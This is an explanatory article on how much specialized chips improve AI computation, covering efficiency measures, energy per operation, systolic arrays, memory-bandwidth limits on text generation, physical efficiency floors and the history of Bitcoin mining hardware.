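# Specialized AI hardware: how large the gains are, how fast they arrive and where they stop

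## What hardware specialization is and how its gains are measured

Hardware specialization means designing a computer chip around one kind of computation. A specialized chip does more of that computation per joule of energy, per dollar and per square millimetre of silicon than a general-purpose processor, but it does other work badly or not at all. Examples of specialized hardware include the video decoder in a phone, Bitcoin mining chips and the chips that train and run modern AI systems. Much of the work AI chips do is multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), because neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications.

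Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors to custom chips in well under a decade. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) puts the resulting gain in speed per unit of chip area at about 600,000 times. If AI chips can still improve through specialization like this, the computing power available for AI could grow by a large factor within a few years, with no advance in how factories make transistors. If AI chips are already specialized, growth has to come from better transistors, more chips and better software.

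The size, speed and limits of these gains matter for compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation or chip performance above which a legal duty or restriction applies. They also matter for the idea of a hardware overhang, where available hardware could support far more capable AI than anyone is running, so that a change in something other than hardware could cause a jump in capability.

### From flexible to fixed chips

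Four types of chip mark out the range from flexible to fixed.

- **CPU** (central processing unit). The main processor of a laptop or server runs any program, and it gives up efficiency to do so. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, fetching and interpreting one instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition.
- **GPU** (graphics processing unit). Engineers first built it to draw images. It has a great many arithmetic units working in parallel, and it gives up speed on programs whose steps have to wait for one another.
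- **FPGA** (field-programmable gate array). Its owner can rewire its circuits after manufacture, and the rewirable connections cost speed and energy. IEEE's *AI Accelerators* places it between the GPU and the ASIC.
- **ASIC** (application-specific integrated circuit). Its designers fix the circuit for one task or a narrow family of tasks, which gives up the chance to follow the task if it changes.

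An AI accelerator is any chip designed mainly for neural networks, whatever its type. CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from a Georgetown University policy centre, counts GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs as AI chips if they sacrifice efficiency on other calculations to gain efficiency on AI.

A chip can be both specialized and programmable. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC, yet it runs many different neural networks. Jeffrey Dean of Google explained in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic, use only a handful of basic operations, and don't need much of the circuitry that makes a CPU fast on arbitrary code. A designer can therefore leave out that circuitry and use the space for multipliers. The first TPU had 65,536 of them in a single block. One instruction can operate a whole block like this,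 which spreads the overhead of handling the instruction over a very large number of multiplications, while software still controls what is multiplied and in what order. According to Dean, the first TPU could run the programs behind about 95% of Google's data-centre demand for neural network predictions at the time.

The TPU's designers specialized in a kind of arithmetic and left the choice of model open, a point that *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) also makes. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, started from programmable GPUs and reached something similar in 2017 by adding matrix units, which it calls tensor cores. A GPU with matrix units can have most of the benefit of specialization and still not count as an ASIC, so whether AI "already runs on ASICs" is a poor guide to how much gain remains.

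### Operations, number formats, training and inference

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, so a count of FLOPs measures an amount of work. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, which is a speed. Writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" loosely for either, so it helps to check which one a figure refers to.

Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, from data. Inference runs the finished model on new inputs. Their hardware needs differ. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so training systems connect many accelerators with fast links. Inference can often use less precise arithmetic, and Dean reported that 8-bit whole numbers were enough for many important models.

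A chip's number format determines how many bits it uses for each number: 32, 16, 8 or, lately, 4. Fewer bits mean less memory traffic and much smaller circuits. The mantissa is the part of a number that holds its significant digits, and a multiplier for a format with M mantissa bits needs a grid of (M+1) × (M+1) small adding circuits. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 23 mantissa bits, so it needs 24 × 24 = 576 adders. The standard 16-bit format needs 121. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the wide range of FP32 but has only 7 mantissa bits, so it needs 64. A designer who switches from FP32 to bfloat16 can fit far more multipliers into the same area and power budget.

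An 8-bit operation is not equivalent to a 32-bit one, so comparisons that mix them need care. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues for holding the definition of computation fixed. Shorter number formats and sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) would then count as ways to deliver that computation more efficiently. If they were part of the definition, the unit of measurement would change along with the efficiency being measured.

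### Four measures of gain

A claim that one chip is 50 times better than another can refer to at least four measures. Speed is operations per second for a whole chip. Energy efficiency is operations per joule, which is the same as operations per second per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. Chips can also be compared by operations per second per dollar of purchase price, or per square millimetre of chip. For the same two chips, the size of the gain can differ greatly from one measure to another.

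| | Old chip | New chip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10 trillion | 500 trillion | 50x |
| Power | 60 W | 1,000 W | |
| Price | $500 | $10,000 | |
| Chip area | 200 mm² | 800 mm² | |
| Operations per joule | 0.17 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 3x |
| Operations per second per dollar | 20 billion | 50 billion | 2.5x |
| Operations per second per mm² | 50 billion | 625 billion | 12.5x |

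All four gains are correct, but they apply to different constraints. A company whose data centre has a fixed electricity supply gets only 3x as much computing from the new chips, because each draws so much more power that the company can run far fewer of them. A buyer with a fixed budget gets 2.5x as much, and somewhat more once electricity costs are included. If factory output is the limit, the gain is 12.5x. The 50x gain matters mostly to someone who needs a lot of computation in one place, for instance to get an answer quickly.

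In published designs, too, the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) uses a search program to design chips for running a Llama language model, and compares its best design at an advanced manufacturing generation (3 nanometres) with its best at an old one (28 nanometres). These chips were modelled, not manufactured. The 3 nm design is 48 times as fast but draws 13.6 times the power, so it does only about 3.5 times as much work per joule. Its area is also 5.5 times smaller, so its speed per square millimetre is about 260 times as high. For the first TPU, the gain per watt was larger than the gain in speed. Dean put it at 15 to 30 times the speed of the CPUs and GPUs of its day, and 30 to 80 times their operations per second per watt.

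A chip's result on a single measure depends on how it is tested. Most published speeds are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy, and in practice many sit idle waiting for data from memory. In *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn that performance per watt varies with the number of requests a chip handles at once, the length of the text, the number format and the sparsity. It also depends on whether the power figure covers only the accelerator or includes the memory, the network and the host computer. They want energy evaluations to state the workload and the power of the full platform, but vendors' headline numbers often omit both.

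### Better than what?

The measured gain from specialized hardware depends more on the baseline than on anything else. CSET estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs on AI work. It equates a thousandfold gain with 26 years of CPU improvement at the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years. But nobody trains leading models on CPUs any more, so current systems already include this gain.

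A GPU that does its arithmetic without matrix units is a more demanding baseline. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, compared matrix units at various number formats with ordinary 32-bit floating-point (FP32) arithmetic on AI hardware. The matrix units' average advantage was about 6x for TF32 (a format that takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying), 11x for 16-bit numbers and 13x for 8-bit integers.

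The measured gain from lower precision can vary widely even on a single chip. Epoch AI writes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, is 59 times faster in 8-bit than in FP32. But the table on the same page lists about 67 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit, which makes it 30 times faster. The twofold difference probably comes from sparsity, since Nvidia also quotes a doubled speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Compared with the chip's matrix units running TF32, at about 490 trillion operations per second, 8-bit is only 4 times faster.

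A poor baseline can mislead specialists too. *Trends in GPU price-performance* tracked FP32 speed, which made hardware progress look slower than it was. One of its researchers later called FP32 "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML", because it leaves out matrix units and shorter number formats.

Any future jump should be measured against the best AI accelerator already on sale. Gains over that baseline are much smaller, at least in the designs researchers have modelled so far. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites work by Davies and Sankaralingam in which a specialized design beats more general 7 nm chips by 2.5x on inference and 2.2x on training, with 7x better power efficiency. Newer chips have since overtaken the 7 nm generation, so the design's lead over today's best chips would be smaller unless it also moved to newer transistors.

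### Process gain and specialization gain

New chips usually come with new transistors, and a fair account has to separate the two. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, and newer nodes give more transistors per square millimetre that use less energy each. Process gain is the part of an improvement that comes from those better transistors. Specialization gain is the part that comes from fitting the chip to the task, with the transistors held equal. They multiply:

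total gain = process gain × specialization gain

If the hypothetical chip's 3x gain per joule included a 2x gain from a better manufacturing process, its design would account for the remaining factor of 1.5. Shorter number formats count as specialization because designers can adopt them without changing the manufacturing process.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff turned this rule into a measurement. Their chip specialization return (CSR) is the total gain divided by the gain expected from the chip's physical resources. In Computer Architecture Today, they put this more plainly as how good a job the designers did with the transistors they had. A chip with twice the FLOP/s of its rival but four times as many equally fast transistors has a relative CSR of one half, so by this measure its design is worse even though the chip is faster.

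The 600,000x gain for Bitcoin looks much less dramatic when the rule is applied. That figure compares custom chips with a CPU. Among the custom chips alone, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that speed per unit of area improved almost 600x, with a factor of about 300 coming from physical resources and a factor of only about 2 from design.

Process gain can also be less than one, in which case the total gain understates the specialization gain. The specialized design that Davies and Sankaralingam proposed uses an older 12 nm process, and their article *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 12 nm to 7 nm alone speeds up AI work by 1.6 to 2 times. The design still wins by 2.5x on inference, so its specialization gain is roughly 4x to 5x if the chips are of similar size.

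The rule's weakness is that it is true by definition. Specialization gain is never observed directly. It is whatever remains after dividing the total gain by an estimate of process gain, so an estimate that is half the true value doubles the apparent specialization gain. The remainder also includes improvements that have little to do with circuits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff deliberately count better algorithms, compilers and software libraries toward CSR, so a chip that runs faster after a software update shows a higher return on the same silicon. Their model treats a larger chip as a physical resource, like a newer process, whereas a plain comparison of speeds would credit the extra area to the design. Measuring per joule or per square millimetre removes most of that problem.

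## Engineering theory: where the gain comes from and what bounds it

Specialized chips save energy mainly by cutting the work that surrounds each calculation. On a general-purpose processor, arithmetic uses a tiny share of the energy, and most of the rest goes to handling instructions and moving data. Today's AI chips have already cut most of the instruction handling, so moving data now uses more energy than handling instructions, and that energy is harder to reduce.

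### What each operation costs

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published a table of the energy that basic operations take on a 45 nm chip, and designers still use it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, reproduced the figures below, which are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
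| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

DRAM is a computer's main memory, which sits on separate chips. One read from it costs as much as 173 floating-point multiplications.

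Processing instructions also uses a lot of energy. To add two numbers, a CPU has to fetch the instruction, decode it, read both numbers from its registers, add them and write the result back. Sentieys, in *Hardware Accelerators for DNNs*, puts a whole instruction at 91 pJ, 42% of it for fetching and decoding. Processors that save time by reordering instructions and guessing which ones come next use even more. According to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, which Dally co-wrote, an integer addition on one such processor, the 28 nm ARM A-15, takes over 250 pJ, of which the addition itself accounts for only 0.063 pJ.

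Newer transistors have reduced the energy needed for some operations more than others. Google engineers updated Horowitz's table to 7 nm in 2021, and Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reports that the average energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.6. DRAM reads improved by 6.3x, but on-chip memory by only 1.3x to 2.4x. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a reader's notes on the same work, gives improvements of 2.1x to 3.2x for multipliers and less than 2x for wires. Moving data around a chip therefore now takes more energy relative to calculating with it.

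### Where the savings come from

A chip with one fixed task can do without fetching and decoding instructions, because its circuit does the same thing on every clock cycle. Alternatively, a designer can keep the instructions and make each one do much more arithmetic, as in the TPU.

Narrower numbers save more energy on multiplication than on data movement. The grid of adders in a multiplier grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. In Horowitz's table, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses about 16 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, which matches (32/8)². The energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its width, since one 32-bit read can bring in four 8-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore cuts the energy for multiplication by a factor of about 16 and for data movement by a factor of 4, so data movement takes a larger share of the total.

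Parallel units make a chip faster but don't reduce the energy per operation, because each added unit uses as much energy as the first. Darwin, a chip design for comparing DNA sequences that Dally helped to develop, has 4,096 parallel units, each with a specialized circuit that completes one step of the comparison in a single cycle, where a CPU needs 37. Together, the circuit and the parallelism make Darwin about 150,000 times as fast as the CPU. The energy per step falls by a factor of 26,000, from 81,000 pJ to 3.1 pJ, and that saving comes from the specialized circuit. Of the remaining 3.1 pJ, calculation uses 0.3 pJ and storing a 4-bit result in a small memory next to the unit uses 2.8 pJ.

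Keeping data on the chip saves more energy the more often a task reuses it. A chip that fetched a number from DRAM for every multiplication would spend over 99% of its energy on fetching. If it kept each number and used it 256 times, the fetch would use 2.5 pJ per multiplication, less than the multiplication does. Matrix multiplication allows a lot of reuse, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but has only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications.

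The last saving comes from short wires. For a 14 nm chip, *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* gives the energy of an 8-bit addition as 0.01 pJ and that of moving one bit one millimetre as 0.1 pJ. Moving an 8-bit number one millimetre therefore takes as much energy as 80 additions. A general-purpose processor has to return each result to a shared store, because any later instruction might need it. If the designer knows which unit will use a result next, they can place that unit beside the one that produces it.

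### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

A systolic array uses all of these savings at once. It is a grid of identical cells, each with a multiplier, an adder and a little storage, and each connected only to its neighbours. Researchers proposed the design in the 1970s, and Google revived it for the TPU.

Before the calculation starts, each cell receives one weight, a number from the matrix of model parameters. On every cycle the cell takes an input from its left and a running total from above. It multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to the total, and passes the new total down and the unchanged input to the right.

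Suppose a 2 × 2 array holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. It receives the input pair (5, 6), then (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one cycle later, when the running total arrives from the top row.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
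| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The bold numbers leaving the bottom of the array are the four entries of the product matrix. The array computed them without sending any running total to memory, and no cell needed its own instruction.

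The first TPU arranges its 65,536 multipliers in a 256 × 256 array, so it uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it once. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk about Google's TPUs, Jouppi (2025) says the array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation by more than 10x.

The design's weakness is the idle cells shown in the table. An n × n array takes R + 2n − 2 cycles to process R rows of input, but does only R cycles' worth of useful work. A 256 × 256 array keeps its cells busy 91% of the time with 5,000 rows, but only 0.2% of the time with a single row, unless other work follows directly behind that row. Cells also sit idle when a layer's dimensions don't match the hardware's. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University describe a unit wired for 16 channels of data processing a first layer with only 3, which would leave over 80%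 of the unit idle.

### What each step of customization recovers

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011, first presented in 2010), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues measured these savings one step at a time. They started with four simple general-purpose processors encoding high-definition H.264 video, and customized them until the processors came close to an ASIC for the same job. They scaled the ASIC's figures to the processors' 90 nm process, so the gap reflects design and not better transistors.

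| Design | Energy per frame, relative to the ASIC |
|---|---|
| Four general-purpose processors | 500x |
| With wide data-parallel units | 50x |
| With custom instructions and storage | 3x |
| ASIC | 1x |

In the first step, the team added units that apply one instruction to between 8 and 18 numbers at once, much as GPUs do. They also let the processors issue two or three operations per cycle and fused common sequences of operations. These changes cut energy tenfold, but about 90% of what remained was overhead. Video encoding uses 8- to 16-bit integers, and an operation on them takes a fraction of a picojoule, while each instruction on the original processors took about 140 pJ. Even when 140 pJ is spread over ten or twenty such operations, the arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the energy.

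The second step brought another factor of 16. The team built instructions they called "magic", each of which does hundreds of operations and has its own storage. One of them searches for where a block of pixels was in the previous frame. It compares 256 pixels in one cycle, and its storage can shift the whole comparison image in any direction in one more cycle. Each part of the encoder needed two or three special units like this, and designing them required a thorough understanding of the algorithm.

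According to Hameed and colleagues, eliminating instruction fetches would have improved the original processors' efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it only 20x, so the rest of the 500x gain had to come from arithmetic circuits that fit the task better.

The 500x gain doesn't carry over to AI. Hameed and colleagues point out that floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so the same overhead matters less. They also expect an ASIC and a processor to use similar amounts of energy on work that consists mostly of memory access.

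### How much overhead AI chips still have

Dally estimated the energy overhead of four Nvidia GPU instructions, from a simple one to a large matrix operation. By his estimate, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data uses 30 pJ for each of the four on a 45 nm process. The last two columns follow from his figures and the number of operations each instruction performs.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total per operation (pJ) |
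|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four-way dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 1,024 | 160 | 30 | 16% | 0.19 |

Dally gives the overhead as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but these figures mix two definitions. The first two compare overhead with arithmetic, while the last two, for the matrix instructions, make sense only as shares of the total. Relative to arithmetic, the overhead of the matrix instructions is 27% and 19%.

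A fixed-function chip could at best remove all of this overhead. If overhead takes a share h of the energy, then:

maximum gain in work per joule = 1 / (1 − h)

With h at 20%, a fixed-function chip could gain at most 1.25x. The same formula gives a limit of 21x for the simple multiply-and-add instruction, which is why specialization produced such large gains before GPUs had matrix units.

The remaining 1.25x gain is also shrinking. Nvidia's Rubin chips process twice as much data in each matrix step, so a calculation that took four passes through a loop can take two, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. If the overhead per step stays the same, its share falls from 20% to 11% and the maximum gain falls to about 1.13x.

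Dally works for a company that sells programmable chips, so a comparison with a competitor's product is a useful check. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* compares Nvidia's T4 GPU with Goya, an ASIC from Habana, on image recognition. The ASIC processed 150 images per second per watt and the GPU 70.6, a gap of 2.1x. That is well above the bound for matrix instructions, but the two chips had nearly identical arithmetic performance per watt, and the article attributes the difference to the ASIC's lower-power type of memory. In genomics, where the GPU had no specialized instruction, an ASIC outperformed it by 64x. The article estimates that adding one suitable instruction to the GPU would close that gap.

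A bound on matrix instructions also doesn't cover the rest of the chip. A fixed-function design might move data between on-chip memories more efficiently, and it wouldn't need silicon for functions that sit idle during matrix work. A gain somewhat above 1.25x over a good GPU is therefore plausible, but removing instructions can't produce a 10x gain.

### When only part of the work gets faster

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when a chip accelerates only part of a task:

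overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. However large s is, the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p). The same formula works for energy.

In the video encoder, the final compression stage used 1.7% of the original energy. It processes data one symbol at a time, so the wide parallel units hardly helped. If the team had left this stage unchanged, the total energy saving could not have exceeded 1/0.017, or 59x, however efficient the rest became. They made this stage 8 times as efficient by redesigning it too, which allowed the whole encoder to reach a 160x energy saving.

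The law also shrinks the gain from a fixed-function AI chip. Suppose matrix instructions take 70% of a GPU's energy and a new chip makes them 1.25 times as efficient. The overall gain is then 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/1.25), or 1.16x.

A different algorithm can change p, and the largest gains often depend on this. Standard software for comparing DNA spent most of its time filtering candidate matches, a step limited by memory speed, and little time aligning them in detail. Specialized hardware would have run that software only 4 to 5 times as fast. The algorithm designed for the Darwin chip cut filtering time by a factor of 200 but required 560 times as much alignment work. The chip could do that work 150,000 times as fast, so the overall speedup was more than 200x, with equal or better sensitivity.

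Most software doesn't allow such a large change. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) puts the energy gain from accelerators at 10x to 1,000x for some applications, but only when DRAM and the other levels of memory are mostly idle. For most CPU applications, the memory system uses more energy than the processor.

### When memory sets the speed

The roofline rule compares how fast a chip can calculate with how fast its memory can supply data:

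speed limit = the lower of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the task does on each byte it reads.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. The 94 GB version Dally described has a memory bandwidth of 3.4 trillion bytes per second. A task therefore has to do at least about 588 operations per byte transferred for the arithmetic units, rather than memory bandwidth, to limit its speed.

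Generating text falls far below that. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard model uses all of its parameters for each one. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, serving a single user:

- For each token the chip reads 70 billion bytes, which takes 70 billion / 3.4 trillion = 20.6 milliseconds.
- It does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, 140 billion operations in all. At peak speed these take 0.07 milliseconds.
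- The task does 2 operations per byte, so the speed limit is 6.8 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of the chip's peak.

The user gets at most 49 tokens per second. An ASIC with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would have the same limit. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double the limit, because it halves the bytes to read.

Serving several users at once raises the number of operations per byte, because the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all of them. With no other memory traffic, about 294 simultaneous users would bring the number to 588. But the chip also has to store and reread a key-value cache for each user, which holds data about the conversation so far. If each cache took 1 GB, only 24 users would fit in memory beside the model. The chip would then produce about 870 tokens per second in total, with its arithmetic units running at only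 6% of their peak.

Reading a prompt differs from generating text because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens allows about 2,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic is the limit. Xu and colleagues' survey of accelerators also describes prompt processing as limited by arithmetic and generation as limited by memory bandwidth. Better multipliers therefore help with training and long prompts, while generation needs faster memory, smaller models, more users per chip, or circuits with the model's weights built in.

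### The physical floor

Nearly all digital chips use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS, and physics sets a minimum on the energy it needs. The lowest theoretical bound is Landauer's limit, the heat a circuit must release when it erases one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A practical transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more to hold its state reliably.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, built up a floor for a complete 4-bit operation from two parts:

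energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part covers the transistors and the second covers charging the wires between them. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches, with 3,000 as a generous maximum. The voltage ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, against roughly 0.7 today, and the other quantities have similar ranges. The calculation uses thousands of random combinations of values from these ranges.

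The paper's central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The paper divides this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, assuming that energy per operation grows with the square of the bit width, and arrives at about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of 5 in either direction, or a range of about 40x to 1,000x.

The comparison also depends on how operations are converted between bit widths. Under the square rule, halving the width should quadruple efficiency, but the H100 only doubles its speed when it goes from 16 bits to 8. Measured in 8-bit operations, the same floor is about 410 times as efficient as the H100.

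Specialization could deliver only part of this improvement. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit work, that third is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. Removing the extra transistors would cut energy use by less than a factor of ten, because many of them hold data or sit idle and use little power. Dally's overhead figures support the same conclusion. The rest of the improvement has to come from better transistors, shorter wires and lower voltage.

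Chips can already run at lower voltage, but it slows them down. An Nvidia test chip from 2023 runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the lowest setting uses about a fifth as much energy per switch as the highest. But the clock speed also drops, from 1,760 to 152 MHz, so matching the chip's full-speed throughput at the lowest voltage takes over ten times as much silicon. At that voltage, the chip does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on data that is half zeros, about a fiftieth of Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

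The floor covers calculation but not main memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation now uses about 0.15 pJ and reading one bit from DRAM uses about 5 pJ. At those figures, the 70-billion-parameter model serving one user would use 2.8 joules per token to read its parameters and about 0.02 joules for arithmetic. Reaching the floor for arithmetic would therefore save less than 1% of the total. The floor estimate also excludes designs unlike today's chips, such as analog circuits, computing inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover much of the energy that CMOS turns into heat.

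Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU efficiency every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. The floor would take longer to dominate costs, because electricity is a small part of them. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, while five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Engineers' shorter-term expectations are well within the limit. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) expected about 10x more from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10x to 100x from more efficient and more specialized models.

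## Bitcoin mining from ordinary processors to custom chips

Bitcoin mining moved from CPUs to custom chips in four years, and the energy per calculation fell about 500-fold. That energy has since fallen by another factor of about 850, but most of the improvement had come by 2016. Few tasks suit specialization this well, so Bitcoin's gains are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

### Why mining suits custom chips

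Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a shared ledger. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To compete, a miner puts a number called a nonce into the block's 80-byte header, runs the header through a function called SHA-256, and runs the result through SHA-256 again. The miner wins if the output is below a target. The function is hard to reverse, so miners try one nonce after another. Each try is a hash, and a machine's hash rate is the number of hashes it does per second.

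*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes how SHA-256, the hash function used in Bitcoin mining, mixes 512 bits of input in 64 rounds of 32-bit additions, rotations (which shift a number's bits around in a circle) and simple logic. One double hash takes a few thousand of these operations, always in the same order, so a designer can build the whole sequence into the circuit. Some steps then need no computation. For example, rotating a number by a fixed amount takes an instruction on a CPU, but on a custom chip it only means connecting the wires in a different order.

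The rounds within a hash must run in sequence, but separate hashes are independent, so a chip with twice as many hashing circuits does twice as many hashes. A mining chip also needs almost no memory, because it can try about 4.3 billion nonces for each header it reads. At 3,000 operations per hash, that is about 160 billion operations for every byte read, compared with 2 for the language model in the previous section when it generates text for a single user.

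A faster mining chip also starts to earn money as soon as its owner switches it on, without customers or new software. But the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of the test to keep new blocks about 10 minutes apart, so extra hash rate changes who receives bitcoins without increasing the total produced. Each miner who upgrades therefore reduces the other miners' income. Taylor calculates that, at the average rate of growth in difficulty, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so miners had a strong reason to want new chips early, even imperfect ones.

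### Four kinds of hardware in four years

The table shows when each kind of hardware arrived and how a good example of it performed. Hash rates are in billions of hashes per second (GH/s). Dividing watts by GH/s gives joules per billion hashes (J/GH).

| Hardware | First used | Example | GH/s | Watts | J/GH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 0.033 | 130 | 3,900 |
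| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 (28 nm) | 0.675 | 200 | 296 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 chips | 0.86 | 39 | 45 |
| First ASICs | January 2013 | ASICMiner Block Erupter (130 nm) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 55 nm ASIC | Mid-2013 | BitFury chip | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 16 nm ASIC | Mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13,500 | 1,323 | 0.098 |

The figures come from Taylor, except for the CPU's power, which is Intel's rating. Miners overclocked that CPU to reach 0.033 GH/s, so it probably used more power than its rating. Some examples are newer than the first hardware of their kind. The Radeon HD 7970, for instance, came out after the first FPGA miners.

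The GPU did 20 times as many hashes per second as the CPU and about 13 times as many per joule. Anyone who could build a PC could also build a GPU mining machine. Enthusiasts hung five GPUs above one cheap motherboard, and one miner put 69 GPUs in a rack cooled by box fans. But GPUs differed greatly in speed, and Nvidia's GTX 570 reached only 0.155 GH/s, less than a quarter of the AMD card's rate.

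FPGA miners introduced the circuit design that the first ASICs copied. It lays out the 64 rounds of SHA-256 as 64 separate circuits in a row, with a little storage between them. Each nonce moves forward one circuit per clock cycle, with other nonces following behind it, so the chip completes one hash per cycle. The board in the table ran at 216 million cycles per second, and its four chips together computed about four times that many hashes per second.

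According to Taylor, FPGAs were up to five times as energy efficient as GPUs, but they cost more for the same hash rate. A four-chip FPGA board cost $1,060, while a GPU with about three-quarters of its speed cost $450. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the board would save about $380 a year in electricity compared with GPUs of equal hash rate, so it would take 16 months to recover the extra purchase cost of about $490. Butterfly Labs sold a similar FPGA miner for only $599, but ASICs arrived before FPGAs could replace GPUs.

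The first ASICs brought a much larger gain. Taylor finds that the Block Erupter, a chip on a USB stick, was 40 times as energy efficient as the AMD GPU and 4.4 times cheaper per unit of hash rate. The chip was made on a 130 nm process, several generations older than the GPU's 28 nm, so the whole gain came from design.

ASICs were cheaper to make than the 4.4x price gain suggests. Avalon, another early manufacturer, sold its first 66 GH/s machines for $1,299 each, or about $20 per GH/s, which was 34 times cheaper than the GPU. In March 2013, after the price of bitcoin had risen, Avalon offered a new batch at about $5,500 per machine. With so few suppliers, prices depended on what a machine could earn, and manufacturers kept part of the gain.

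### Recomputing the later gains

By 2017, the best 16 nm miners from BitFury used about 0.07 J/GH. Taylor says this made them 100 times as energy efficient as the first 130 nm ASICs and 8,000 times as efficient as GPU miners. The first ratio fits the other figures, since 7.6 / 0.07 is 108, but the second is about twice what they imply. Dividing the GPU's 296 J/GH by 0.07 gives about 4,200, and multiplying the first ASICs' 40x gain over the GPU by the later 100x gain gives about 4,000.

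A gain of 8,000x would require a GPU that used 560 J/GH, so Taylor may have had an older or less suitable card in mind. For the AMD card, 4,000x is the better figure. For the Antminer S9, measured as a whole machine, the gain is about 3,000x.

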